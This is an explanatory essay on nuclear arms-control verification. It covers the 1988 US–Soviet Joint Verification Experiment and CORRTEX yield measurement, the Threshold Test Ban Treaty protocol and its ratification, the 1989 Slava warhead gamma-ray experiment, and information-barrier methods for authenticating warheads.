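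The largest errors can come from the container around the bomb. American test canisters could be 15 meters long, which is comparable to the distances in the table, so the shock wave may start out more like a cylinder than a sphere. According to van der Vink and Paine, placing the device at one end of its canister can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. A host could use this to cheat, so inspectors need limits on the size of the canister and the hole. They also need to watch the crew lower the bomb and backfill the shaft, but this brings them close to another country's weapon.

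### What the cable and the crews could reveal

A nuclear explosion emits a burst of radio-frequency energy called an electromagnetic pulse, and a long cable a few meters away acts as a good antenna for it. The detailed shape of the pulse would reveal sensitive information about how the bomb was designed and how well it worked. The pulse can't simply be filtered out, because CORRTEX uses its arrival to mark the start of the explosion and needs the elapsed time to determine the yield. The recorder therefore has to register when the pulse arrives without preserving its shape.

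American engineers designed the CORRTEX recorder to avoid measuring the sensitive part. Lamb notes that the United States could insist on the same restriction for any Soviet recorder in Nevada, and that the parties could require Faraday cages, metal enclosures that shield the equipment from stray signals. The January demonstrations presumably helped, because a host that has examined the electronics can judge what they can store instead of relying on the other side's promise, which would be worth little.

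The crews posed a different kind of risk because, over weeks of drilling and preparation, they would learn how the host ran its tests. They would also have to look at the canister's exterior to check that it met the limits. Lamb considered this tolerable for ordinary bombs but more serious for nuclear directed-energy weapons, which channel a bomb's energy into a beam, because their larger and more elaborate canisters could reveal the design. The American government studied these risks for its own site and concluded that it could accept Soviet monitoring crews there.

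Both sides relied on physical barriers and searches. In Nevada, an orange plastic fence surrounded the Soviet trailer camp, and Americans could enter only by invitation. A second fence enclosed the cables between the Soviet equipment and the bomb, with signs warning that guards could use deadly force. The United States conducted six other nuclear tests while the Soviet visitors were there, and each time it kept the visitors in the town of Mercury, 35 miles from the experiment.

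The agreement also allowed unlimited searches of personal belongings. On July 17 Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed at Semipalatinsk. American officials called it a misunderstanding, and the State Department said the three would not go back. It is the only reported breach, and it had nothing to do with the CORRTEX recorder, which engineers had spent years making discreet.

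Radiochemical analysis was a better-established way to measure yield, and the United States used it as the standard for judging the accuracy of CORRTEX. In this method, scientists compare the materials in the original bomb with the fission fragments and fusion products in the debris. Lamb gives three reasons why governments did not usually consider it for treaty monitoring. Inspectors would have to take measurements at the test site, a precise result might require knowledge of the bomb's design, and the debris would reveal more about the bomb's design and performance than the host would want to share. The experiment therefore did not include radiochemical analysis.

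### How accurate the measurements were

Press reports put the expected yield of Kearsarge at about 140 kilotons. The American seismic network reportedly confirmed that figure, and the Soviet news agency Tass said that distant Soviet seismic stations had also measured 140. Readings from the two American cables were higher. Lamb cites reports of just over 150 kilotons from one and just over 160 from the other. Van der Vink and Paine, following the *Washington Post*, give a range of about 155 to 163.

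This was embarrassing because the two governments had agreed to count the reading from the emplacement hole as the yield. Both American cables reportedly read above 150 kilotons, so by that rule the United States had exceeded the treaty limit during a test meant to demonstrate how to enforce it. Tass ran the story under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation.'" C. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, replied that the yield was clearly below the threshold and that neither side had a problem with it. He was probably right about the yield. But to make that claim, he had to set aside the readings from CORRTEX, the method his government was promoting, and rely on other evidence. Some of that evidence came from seismology, which his government had called inadequate.

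The State Department had said that CORRTEX was accurate to within 15 percent in Nevada. Lamb calculates that if this was true and the bomb yielded 140 kilotons, the chance of one reading above 150 and the other above 160 was about one in 300. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, the chance is about one in 20. Both figures assume that the errors in the two cables' readings are independent, which is doubtful because the cables sit in the same rock beside the same bomb and analysts use the same formula for both. A shared error of about 40 centimeters in the radius would make 140 kilotons read as 160. The bomb may also have been larger than planned, and the Department of Energy reportedly ordered a radiochemical analysis to find out.

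The Soviet explosion went more smoothly. In a 1989 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Sykes and Ekström estimated its yield from seismic waves at 113 kilotons, which agreed with the measurement at the site. The estimate used the correction for Kazakhstan's geology that seismologists had defended for years, so the agreement supported their position. However, the comparison did not rest on an officially published yield. According to van der Vink and Paine, the American government refused to release the yield of this test or of the five earlier Soviet tests, although Moscow had given permission. After the Soviet Union dissolved, a court dismissed a lawsuit seeking the yields.

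The secrecy mattered to everybody outside the two governments. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic observatory, analyzed 96 explosions at the part of the Soviet site where the largest tests took place in its *Semiannual Technical Summary* (1989). It could find a published discussion of the yield of only one, a 1965 blast of about 111 kilotons that had blown open a crater and so was a poor guide to tests that stayed underground. NORSAR also found that the northeast and southwest of the area differed by about 0.15 magnitude units, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in yield on the formula that Sykes later published. Seismologists can therefore learn little from a single calibration explosion about tests on the other side of the same site unless they correct for the difference.

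The experiment did reasonably well on accuracy. The cable readings for Kearsarge were 11 to 16 percent above the seismic figure, well inside the factor of 1.3 that Washington wanted, and the two methods agreed on the Soviet explosion. But two explosions are weak evidence that 95 readings in 100 would fall within that factor. Even a method with an uncertainty of a factor of two would come within a factor of 1.3 of the truth twice in a row nearly 30 percent of the time. The results also did not support the argument that CORRTEX was clearly superior.

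Arms Control Wonk (2018) credits the experiments with correcting mistaken assumptions of Soviet cheating. The two explosions may deserve only part of that credit, but the official language did soften. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. The new yield data, the rock cores and years of argument by seismologists probably all contributed.

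### Whether the experiment protected secrets

On the day of the Semipalatinsk test, the White House declared that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988), though it could hardly have known so soon whether either claim was true.

The argument that the experiment was nonintrusive relies mostly on the hosts' precautions. They could inspect the recorder, fence off the cables, restrict the visitors' movements and search their bags. No public account describes a leak of bomb design through the measurements, but this is only limited reassurance, because an intelligence service that had learned something from the cable would have kept quiet about it. The experiment also did not include an obvious test of leakage, in which the hosts' own specialists would try to reconstruct secrets from the other side's recordings, though they may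 have done this privately.

The experiment showed that two nuclear establishments could admit foreign crews for months and keep control of what those crews saw and carried away. This addressed the Soviet fear of spying more directly than the debate over accuracy could. The Nevada explosion alone cost $25 million.

### What participants said about trust

People who took part tend to mention trust before the yield measurements. Their accounts are best read as testimony, because many of them later built careers or friendships on the cooperation that followed.

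Before Kearsarge, Robinson told the Los Angeles Times that each side was surprised at how well things were going, and that he still could not believe American military transports had flown across thousands of miles of Soviet territory and landed at Semipalatinsk. Wade, who had spent 40 years building weapons against the Soviet Union, described an emotional response to seeing Soviet specialists arrive. The Soviet personnel in Nevada declined to be interviewed, so the reports from that summer are one-sided.

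Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada and became Russia's first minister of atomic energy, later recalled that he had always dreamed of seeing how the Americans worked there. In an account from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, he described them as "excellent experts, very friendly, very warm people." Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of one of the two main Soviet weapons laboratories, later told the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies that both sides had built trust by doing the work step by step. He remembered an American at Semipalatinsk saying that, after meeting Soviet people, he could no longer imagine how the two countries could start a war, and Avrorin considered this the most important result.

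In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in 1988, traces the later joint work between American and Russian weapons laboratories partly to the experiment, and credits much of its success to trust and personal friendship. By 1996 the laboratories were working together on controlling nuclear materials. This cooperation can be checked, which gives his account more support than warm memories alone, but there is no way to confirm that the experiment helped cause it. The Soviet Union had also collapsed by then, and both governments had new reasons to want their weapons scientists to cooperate.

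The trust was real enough to the people who describe it, but it did not extend very far into their governments. In 2013 both countries sent official delegations to Nevada for the 25th anniversary. Five years later, the most notable feature of the 30th anniversary was official silence on both sides, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. Veterans at the Russian laboratory in Snezhinsk still wrote to Hecker, asking him to pass on their congratulations to the Americans.

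## From the experiment to treaty rules

According to the Reagan Library, American and Soviet negotiators returned to Geneva after the Semipalatinsk explosion in September 1988 to finish the rules for checking the two unratified treaties. That took nearly 21 months. On June 1, 1990, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The treaty has five short articles, but the protocol is detailed enough to specify the density of gravel and who may hold a camera. The treaty and protocol came into force on December 11, 1990.

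The negotiators copied some features of the experiment and changed others. In 1988 each side ran a measuring cable down the hole that held the bomb, but the protocol allows the inspector's cables only in the satellite hole beside it. Although the United States had declined to record seismic waves inside the Soviet Union during the experiment, the protocol gives each inspector three seismic stations on the host's territory. Soviet inspectors use stations in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington state, and American inspectors use stations at Arti, Novosibirsk and Obninsk. For the largest tests the inspector may use cables, seismometers or both, so neither government had to concede that the other's preferred instrument was better.

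### The main rules and the reasons for them

The protocol, printed with the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974), gives few reasons for its rules. Most of the rules follow from the physics of the cable measurement. The reasons for others appear in findings that Senator David Boren, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, put on record in September 1990.

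The host announces each large test at least 200 days ahead and states whether the planned yield exceeds 35 kilotons and whether it exceeds 50. Above 50 kilotons, the inspector may measure the yield. Above 35 kilotons, the inspector may conduct an on-site inspection, which includes examining the hole and the rock, taking core samples and watching the crew lower the bomb. This inspection provides information about the rock that makes distant seismic readings easier to interpret, but it does not measure the yield itself.

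The 35- and 50-kiloton levels are far below the 150-kiloton limit, which makes cheating harder. A host that wanted to explode 300 kilotons without visitors would have to make the blast look smaller than 35 kilotons, about a ninth of its true size. According to *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance* (Boren, 1990), the most plausible way to do this is to set off the bomb in a huge underground cavity that muffles the seismic signal. Digging one in secret would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the United States might still notice. The committee conceded that the lower levels would be harder to monitor than the 150-kiloton limit, but thought they would still deter a major violation.

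A host could also avoid measurement by testing only small bombs. The protocol therefore says that if the host conducts fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the inspector may run cables at two of that year's largest tests. The stated purpose of this rule is to build confidence and improve each side's remote monitoring.

The satellite hole must run 11 meters from the bomb's hole, give or take three meters for a vertical shaft. A deviation within that tolerance does no harm if both sides know exactly where the hole went, but an undetected one can distort the yield estimate. If the hole were 14 meters away and the inspector believed it was 11, the formula that the Reagan administration proposed would put a 300-kiloton explosion at about 158 kilotons, based on a reading taken 1.3 milliseconds after the blast. The protocol therefore lets the inspector survey both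 holes before the cables go in and survey the satellite hole again afterward.

A long canister also distorts the reading, as does an open pipe that lets energy escape upward. In a standard vertical test, the canister may be no more than 12 meters long and three meters wide, and it must have a plug at least a meter thick, called a choke section, on top. Some American canisters were longer than 12 meters, so the United States had accepted a rule that some of its own tests would not meet.

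A host may still conduct a test with an unusual layout, but above 50 kilotons the inspector can then ask for up to three satellite holes and a reference test. The reference test is a second explosion with a standard layout, between 300 and 2,000 meters away, at a similar depth and on the same side of the water table. Cables can't reliably measure the unusual test, so the inspector uses them to measure the reference test and records both explosions with distant seismometers. Because the waves pass through nearly the same rock, any error in the correction for geology affects both seismic readings equally and cancels out when they are compared. If the reference test measures 120 kilotons by cable and the unusual test registers 0.1 magnitude units higher on the seismometers, the unusual test's yield is about 160 kilotons by Sykes's formula for the Kazakhstan site.

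### Why the text is so long

Much of the protocol consists of smaller rules that each block a way to distort the measurement, disrupt the host's work or learn too much. The reasons in this table are inferences from what each rule does.

| Rule | What could happen without it | Party it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Filling around the canister has at least 60 percent of the density of the surrounding rock | The shock wave crosses loose material at a different speed and the yield comes out wrong | Inspector |
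| Bombs exploded in one test sit at least 50 meters apart | One shock wave crushes the cable meant for another | Inspector |
| No other test takes place within 15 minutes of a reference test | Overlapping waves blur the seismic comparison | Inspector |
| The inspector decides within 20 days whether to monitor a test, and can reconsider only if the host moves it or raises its yield above 50 kilotons | Late demands disrupt the host's schedule | Host |
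| The host need not postpone a test because the inspector's equipment fails | A broken recorder becomes a veto | Host |
| The host's staff take the photographs, at the inspector's request | A visitor photographs more than the agreed object | Host |

Boren similarly classes the protocol's rules on data, standard layouts and the reliability of CORRTEX as essential for verification, and its rules on escorts, travel, baggage searches and equipment checks as essential for counterintelligence. His committee worried that a joint commission set up by the protocol could later change either set of rules without asking the Senate.

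### Whose equipment, and who keeps the data

The inspecting state brings the measuring equipment because it would not trust a recorder built by the host. The host has to worry that a foreign recorder contains a hidden sensor, so the treaty's protocol first gives it up to 45 days to examine a sample of every component. The host may reject anything that could reveal secrets or endanger the test.

For each test, the inspector can then deliver two identical sets in sealed containers. The host picks one for use and adds its own seals. It may take the other apart for up to 30 days with no inspector present. The inspector knows that nobody has opened the set it will use, and the host knows that the inspector could not predict which set would be taken apart. If the inspector hid a bug in one of the two sets, and the host's engineers could find any bug in the set they examined, the bug would escape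 discovery half the time. An inspector that tried this in five tests would escape discovery in all five one time in 32. For the cables that go underground, the host mixes the two sets and divides them again at random before choosing.

Two devices keep the recorder from capturing the revealing shape of the bomb's electromagnetic pulse. A trigger conditioner turns the pulse into a simple timing signal, and an "anti-intrusiveness device" interrupts any signal on the cable that is unrelated to the shock wave. The host supplies the anti-intrusiveness device from models that both sides have approved, and controls it alone once everyone has left the area. A dishonest host could use it to cut off the measurement itself, so the inspector may test the device until the final rehearsal, and equipment in the recording trailer monitors how long the interruption lasts.

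After the explosion, both sides enter the recording trailer together. The inspectors make two identical copies of the data, the host chooses one, and the inspectors keep the other and nothing else. The host then has another 30 days alone with the used equipment and may erase its memory. The host therefore knows exactly which data the inspectors took home.

### Whether the experiment caused ratification

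According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), the success of the experiments led to ratification. The sequence of events supports this view. The Senate had twice failed to complete ratification, and a number of senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions well enough. In September 1990 Boren's committee concluded that American monitoring, together with the new protocol, was sufficient. On September 25 the Senate consented to both treaties unanimously. Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562* (1990) records a vote of 98 to 0 on the companion treaty on peaceful explosions. Ifft, who had been deputy head of the American team that negotiated the 1974 treaty, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the experiments gave both sides more confidence and that ratification then "proceeded smoothly."

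Seismologists object that the technical problem had already been solved. A year before the experiment, Evernden and Marsh argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) that the charges of Soviet cheating came from failing to account properly for the difference in geology. Van der Vink and Paine add that in 1974 American officials had considered limits of 75, 100 and 150 kilotons, all of which foreign seismic stations could readily monitor. The officials chose 150 because the secretary of defense insisted on it. Ifft recalls that British seismologists had long produced lower and better estimates of Soviet yields, and that Washington eventually accepted them.

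This objection is largely right about the science. But a verification method has to satisfy two-thirds of the Senate as well as seismologists, and the experiment produced data that no outside argument could supply. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) credits close cooperation under the threshold treaty with producing a shared understanding of how magnitude relates to yield at the two sites. The United States delayed ratification partly because it lacked information that it would have received by ratifying under the original 1974 rules.

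Van der Vink and Paine make the more political charge that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the weaknesses of seismology in order to keep testing. In 1986 Reagan had proposed to Gorbachev that the two sides repair the verification rules of the old treaties before negotiating further limits. When Bush sent the treaties to the Senate in 1990, his administration added that an undefined period of implementation would have to pass before any new restrictions. Between the date the limit took effect and ratification 14 years later, the United States conducted about 220 underground nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

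The charge fits the Reagan and Bush years well but doesn't explain the whole delay. Jimmy Carter had withdrawn both treaties from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban, and he got neither the ban nor ratification. Supporters of a ban feared that the threshold treaty would become a substitute for it, while supporters of testing feared that the treaty would lead to a ban. Ifft thinks history proved both sides partly right. This objection concerns whether ratification was worth having. Even if CORRTEX was a delaying tactic, the experiment may have ended the delay by removing the excuse for it.

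Gorbachev's openness is the strongest rival explanation for the change in Soviet policy. His government had already suspended its own tests for a time and accepted American measuring cables in principle before either of the 1988 explosions. Ifft writes that the negotiators took full advantage of this openness. The experiment would not have happened without it, so it is hard to credit the experiment with the change.

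Gorbachev could order his test site to admit Americans, but a protocol also needed technical details he could not supply, such as how thick a choke section should be and how to stop a cable from picking up a bomb's pulse. The experiment gave both sides' engineers months of practice with these problems. It was not the only source of the rules, since, as Lamb notes, the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions already allowed hydrodynamic measurement in some cases.

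The most defensible conclusion is that Gorbachev made a deal possible and the experiment made its rules workable. To say that the experiment caused ratification would overstate its role. By 1990, better missile accuracy had also made very large warheads less important, so the treaty's limits mattered less to the Pentagon than they would have in 1976. The experiment also left the Senate with concerns about spying. Two years after Soviet crews had lived in Nevada, Boren's committee found that the government still had no complete assessment of the risks of hosting them, and recommended that the president not bring the treaty into force until he could certify that counterintelligence was ready. Boren dropped the demand after a letter of assurance from Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser.

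### Two uses before testing stopped

The new rights applied only to tests at least 200 days after the treaty took effect, or from the end of June 1991. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test on October 24, 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect, and Gorbachev announced a moratorium in October 1991. The Americans, who had pushed hardest for the cables, therefore never used them under the treaty.

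Soviet and then Russian teams monitored two American tests, according to Ifft. One was probably Hoya, a test of between 20 and 150 kilotons in September 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Test Shakes Las Vegas* reported that Soviet scientists had spent several weeks watching the preparations but were absent on the day of the explosion. Their absence fits an on-site inspection, in which inspectors check the hole and the rock but have no instruments to run during the test. The United States stopped testing in September 1992, after Congress voted for a moratorium.

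The protocol's rules were used only twice, which is too few times to show how well they would have worked against a determined cheat or in a serious dispute. Their practical value lay mostly in getting the treaty ratified and in showing that two rivals could agree on such detailed access.

### Nuclear testing since October 2025

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty renews automatically every five years unless one party gives notice. Early in the Obama administration, Ifft noted that the treaty's rules would apply again if either country resumed testing, but he doubted that either had the equipment and trained inspectors ready.

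On October 30, 2025, President Donald Trump announced on social media that he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said three days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. On November 5, Vladimir Putin told Russian agencies to draft proposals on possible preparations for testing. China's foreign ministry said China was keeping to its own moratorium.

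New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough to face China's buildup. New START did not cover testing, so its end left the 1990 protocol legally intact. But the two countries lost their main legal framework for inspecting each other's nuclear bases, although those inspections had already stopped in 2020. Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model of arms control to three major nuclear powers. It sees more room for agreements about AI in nuclear forces. One reason is that the standards and testing practices for commercial technology are already partly public.

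That same month, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020, and muffled its seismic signal. He said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China denied the charge, and the organization that runs the global monitoring network said its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion.

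The 1990 rules could not settle such a dispute. China is not a party to them, and they allow even an on-site inspection only at yields around a hundred times larger than a few hundred tons. The cable method is unreliable at that size. Muffling is also much easier, because the cavity needs roughly a thousandth of the volume that would hide a 300-kiloton explosion. The dispute is now over whether an experiment produced any nuclear explosion at all, rather than whether an explosion was below 150 kilotons.

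One American proposal did address that claim. In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, said the United States was open to letting other countries observe its subcritical experiments in return for the same access to theirs. In these experiments, chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Visitors would bring radiation detectors to confirm that no such reaction had occurred. This would put foreign instruments close to material and designs that every nuclear power keeps secret.

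## Measuring a warhead while hiding its design

Checking a warhead without exposing secrets is harder than checking an explosion. In 1988 a single number, the yield, was enough to show whether an explosion was lawful, and both governments were willing to share it. No such number exists for a warhead in its container. An inspector has to detect the materials inside, and the radiation that identifies them also depends on how much of them there is and what surrounds them.

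Plutonium and uranium come in several isotopes, variants of an element with different atomic weights, and each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. Gamma rays at 414 kiloelectronvolts (keV) indicate plutonium-239 and those at 186 keV indicate uranium-235, the two main ingredients of nuclear weapons. Metal absorbs low-energy gamma rays more readily than high-energy ones, so the relative strengths of gamma rays at different energies show what lies between the material and the detector. On average, a 186-keV gamma ray travels only about a third of a millimeter through uranium, so an inspector who detects many of them knows there is little heavy metal outside the uranium-235. Neutrons come mostly from plutonium-240, an impurity in weapons plutonium, and counting them helps an inspector estimate the plutonium's mass.

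### The Black Sea experiment

On July 5, 1989, American scientists measured these gamma rays from a Soviet warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. According to Fetter and von Hippel, neither government had ever knowingly let outsiders bring a high-resolution gamma detector so close to one of its warheads.

The dispute was about nuclear cruise missiles on ships. Moscow wanted to limit them, while Washington said nobody could verify a limit. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to test verification methods together, but Cochran (1989), in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, complains that the United States then did nothing and opposed the *Slava* visit. The US Navy refused to confirm or deny which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, and feared Soviet inspectors would expect a similar visit in return. The NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences again went ahead without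 the US government.

Scientists also disagreed about how far away detectors could find a warhead. One Soviet academician had claimed a range of kilometers. *Detecting nuclear warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), a joint American and Soviet study, put the range at tens of meters for an unshielded weapon.

The Soviet navy removed all but one of the cruise missiles from the *Slava*'s 16 launch tubes. The Americans set a germanium detector, which measures the energy of each gamma ray precisely, on the loaded tube, about 73 centimeters from the warhead. Cochran's 2011 account says that the hosts allowed ten minutes of recording and that a KGB officer stood over the scientists to enforce the limit. The time limit was one of the hosts' few controls on what the visitors could record. Cochran and Fetter slipped in some setup and calibration runs before the official count began, and left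 with about 24 minutes of data.

Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, report 393 gamma rays per second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube beside it and 11 on the deck 27 meters away. The data clearly showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239. They also show how quickly a warhead disappears into the background. If a detector at distance *r* counts *C* gamma rays per second, of which *B* are background, and an inspector needs at least *C*<sub>min</sub> to suspect a warhead, then the greatest useful distance is

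$$r_{\max} = r\,\sqrt{\frac{C-B}{C_{\min}-B}}$$

The team estimated the background on the launch tube at about 22 counts per second. Because the background varied by about a factor of two around the ship, an inspector would need to see the count double before suspecting a warhead, which limits the detection range to about 3 meters. A larger detector or a longer count would not help. If the background were the same everywhere, a 4 percent rise would be suspicious and the range would be about 15 meters. Looking for the specific gamma-ray energies of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 works better, because ordinary materials contain almost none of these isotopes. Fetter and colleagues calculate that this would have worked about 4 meters above the warhead.

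Soviet scientists from the Kurchatov Institute did better by detecting neutrons. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990) describe two helicopters that flew past the *Slava* with large neutron detectors, one at about 30 meters and the other at nearly 80. The scientists divided the ship into ten zones and counted a signal only if it exceeded the background by three standard deviations. On the closer pass, the zone with the warhead gave 6.9 neutrons per second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. On the farther pass it gave 2.9, just over a threshold of 2.7. Detection took no more than ten seconds. The closer pass also produced a "maybe" in a zone where the *Slava* supposedly had no warhead.

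The helicopter system, the best verification instrument at Yalta, had been in use for more than a decade. The Soviet navy had used it to spy on American ships before deciding to show it to the Americans. Belyaev and colleagues say that it detected nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979, and they name the aircraft carrier *America* among the ships inspected. Soviet scientists later told Cochran that the helicopters could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one.

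Two other Soviet detectors failed. One, on a truck aboard a ship sailing alongside, picked up radioactivity from the *Slava*'s steel but could not distinguish the warhead from it. The other was on shore, too far away to detect the warhead. Shielding would have defeated more of the instruments. A thick layer of tungsten inside the launch tube could have hidden the warhead from the germanium detector, although an inspector could have found the tungsten by looking inside the tube or passing gamma rays through it.

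These ranges matter in a current dispute over whether Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) discusses how anyone could prove that a satellite 1,200 miles up contains a warhead, and cites the *Slava* experiment. The designers of the helicopter system said its range was at most 150 meters.

The original dispute ended without any verification. In the fall of 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships, and both navies did so.

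### What the spectrum gave away

Fetter and colleagues tried to work out the warhead's design from their own data. They built a simple model, with plutonium surrounded by explosive, steel and uranium, and adjusted the thickness of each layer until the predicted gamma rays matched the measurements. Many designs fit. The plutonium could weigh from 3 to 6 kilograms, and the explosive could be 3 to 10 centimeters thick, because a change in one part could offset a change in another. They concluded that measurements of less than an hour from a few positions would not reveal sensitive details.

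They did learn, however, that the plutonium was about 96 percent plutonium-239. The uranium was highly enriched throughout, which surprised the Americans, who had expected strong signals from uranium-238 to hide those from uranium-235. Traces of uranium-232 showed that Soviet factories had made weapons with uranium recycled from reactors.

Weapons laboratories could extract more from the data because they already knew about warhead design. According to Cochran, Russian weapons laboratories disputed the claim that the data revealed no secrets. He was told that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California had searched a library of American designs for the one that best matched the spectrum. They reportedly identified a two-stage weapon that burned highly enriched uranium. This account is secondhand, and Cochran did not think the finding harmed Soviet security, but it undermines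 the published analysis's reassurance. How much a measurement reveals depends on what the analyst already knows, which the host can't measure.

More access would also have revealed more about the weapon. In 1989 Cochran wrote that a series of readings a few centimeters apart might have shown whether it had two stages and how far apart they were. He suggested an instrument that would record only whether certain gamma-ray energies were present. It would protect the weapon's details but might discard data needed to tell a warhead from some other lump of plutonium. Engineers therefore turned to machines that take the full measurement but keep it hidden.

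### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is the hardware, software and procedures that keep a secret measurement from the inspector while letting an agreed answer through. For plutonium it works roughly like this:

1. The host puts a closed container into the detectors. A germanium detector measures gamma rays to identify the plutonium and its isotopes. A second detector counts neutrons that arrive almost together, because a single splitting nucleus often releases several at once. Combined with the isotope data, these counts give the mass.

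2. A computer in a shielded enclosure receives the raw data. The enclosure blocks radio signals in both directions, so the machine can't broadcast the secret and nobody outside can tamper with it by radio.

3. The computer compares each result with a threshold that both sides set beforehand. If the threshold is 2 kilograms and the object contains 3.7, the computer reduces 3.7 to "yes."

4. Only this answer leaves the enclosure, as a green or red light. The display has no screen or printer that could show the measurement itself.

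5. The machine discards the measurement before anyone opens it. Engineers can use memory that goes blank without power, along with a "watchdog" circuit that shuts the system down if somebody opens a door during a secret measurement.

MacArthur (2000), in *Information Barriers*, describes a good barrier as a series of moderately strong shells rather than one very strong one, so that no single failure releases the secret. The inspector also needs to know that the green light results from measuring the object in the detector. The machine therefore has an open mode, in which both sides can see all the data from a non-secret test source, and a secure mode for secret objects. The open mode shows that the machine can measure correctly, but the inspector still has to trust that it behaves the same way in secure mode. Engineers have found this problem harder to solve than hiding the data.

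The parties must also fix the thresholds in advance. Suppose the inspector knows that a weapon contains less than 6.4 kilograms of plutonium and may choose a new threshold after each measurement. The inspector could halve the remaining range each time and find the mass to within 50 grams in seven measurements, even though the equipment shows only a light.

### Attributes and templates

An attribute is a property that an object either has or lacks, such as containing more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. A template is a stored measurement of a reference warhead that the machine compares with measurements of other objects. Both methods need an information barrier, but checking an attribute tests whether an object has that property, while comparing it with a template tests whether it matches the reference warhead.

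Passing an attribute test shows that an object contains material typical of weapons, but not that it is a weapon, since a suitable lump of plutonium may pass too. But the inspector can test the machine with harmless sources, and nobody has to store a secret between inspections. Attribute tests can also cover many kinds of warhead.

Matching a template is a much more demanding test, which shows that an object closely resembles the reference warhead. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, by Yan and Glaser, describes a blind trial in which one American system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components. The same system could detect changes of about 4 percent in the amount of nuclear material, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A template can be simple. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead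 Verification*, by Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), reports that another system used only 16 numbers, each the gamma-ray count in one band of energies. That system was developed from one that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas had used since 1994 to identify plutonium components in containers.

However, a template is reliable only if the reference object is a real warhead. If the host supplies a fake, every matching fake will pass. Inspectors could choose the reference warhead at random from missiles already on duty, so a host that wanted them to pick a fake would have to arm a good share of its missiles with fakes. The template is also secret, so it has to be stored in a way that prevents the inspector from reading it and the host from changing it. Later designs try to compare warheads without storing a secret.

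| | Attributes | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| What a pass supports | The object has the agreed properties | The object closely matches the reference |
| What the parties must keep | Public thresholds and test sources | A secret measurement or the reference object |
| How a host might cheat | Build an object that meets the thresholds without being a weapon | Supply a false reference or alter the stored template |
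| Where it fits best | Mixed types of warhead | Many warheads of one type |

A host could also, in principle, pass an isotope test by wrapping lower-grade plutonium in a layer of weapons-grade metal, because a gamma detector measures mainly the surface. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) point out in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* that 2.4 millimeters of plutonium absorbs half of its own gamma rays at 600 keV. Uranium is harder to check because most of its useful gamma rays have low energies and are stopped by a little shielding. This helps explain why the early systems dealt only with plutonium.

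### How much a low threshold hides

A pit is the core of a nuclear weapon's first stage. The United States has declassified the fact that every American pit with plutonium contains at least 500 grams of it. If an American pit passes a 500-gram test, the inspector learns nothing new about its mass, so the threshold protects the secret well but leaves plenty of room for cheating.

Suppose a host declares 100 containers, each with 4 kilograms of plutonium. The figure is invented, although the United States has said that 4 kilograms is hypothetically enough for one bomb. If *N* is the number of containers, *m* the mass in each and *T* the threshold, the host can remove almost

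$$N \times (m - T)$$

and every container will still pass.

| Threshold (kilograms) | Plutonium the host could remove from 100 containers (kilograms) | Equivalent in 4-kilogram bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 350 | 87 |
| 2.0 | 200 | 50 |
| 3.6 | 40 | 10 |

The host could also divide the plutonium from a few warheads among many fake ones. Thirteen pits contain 52 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 100 objects of 520 grams each. If the machine tested only mass and isotopes, the host could pass these objects off as 100 surrendered weapons. It would have to recast the metal secretly, which would be expensive, and the scheme would fail if inspectors had tracked the warheads since their removal from the missiles.

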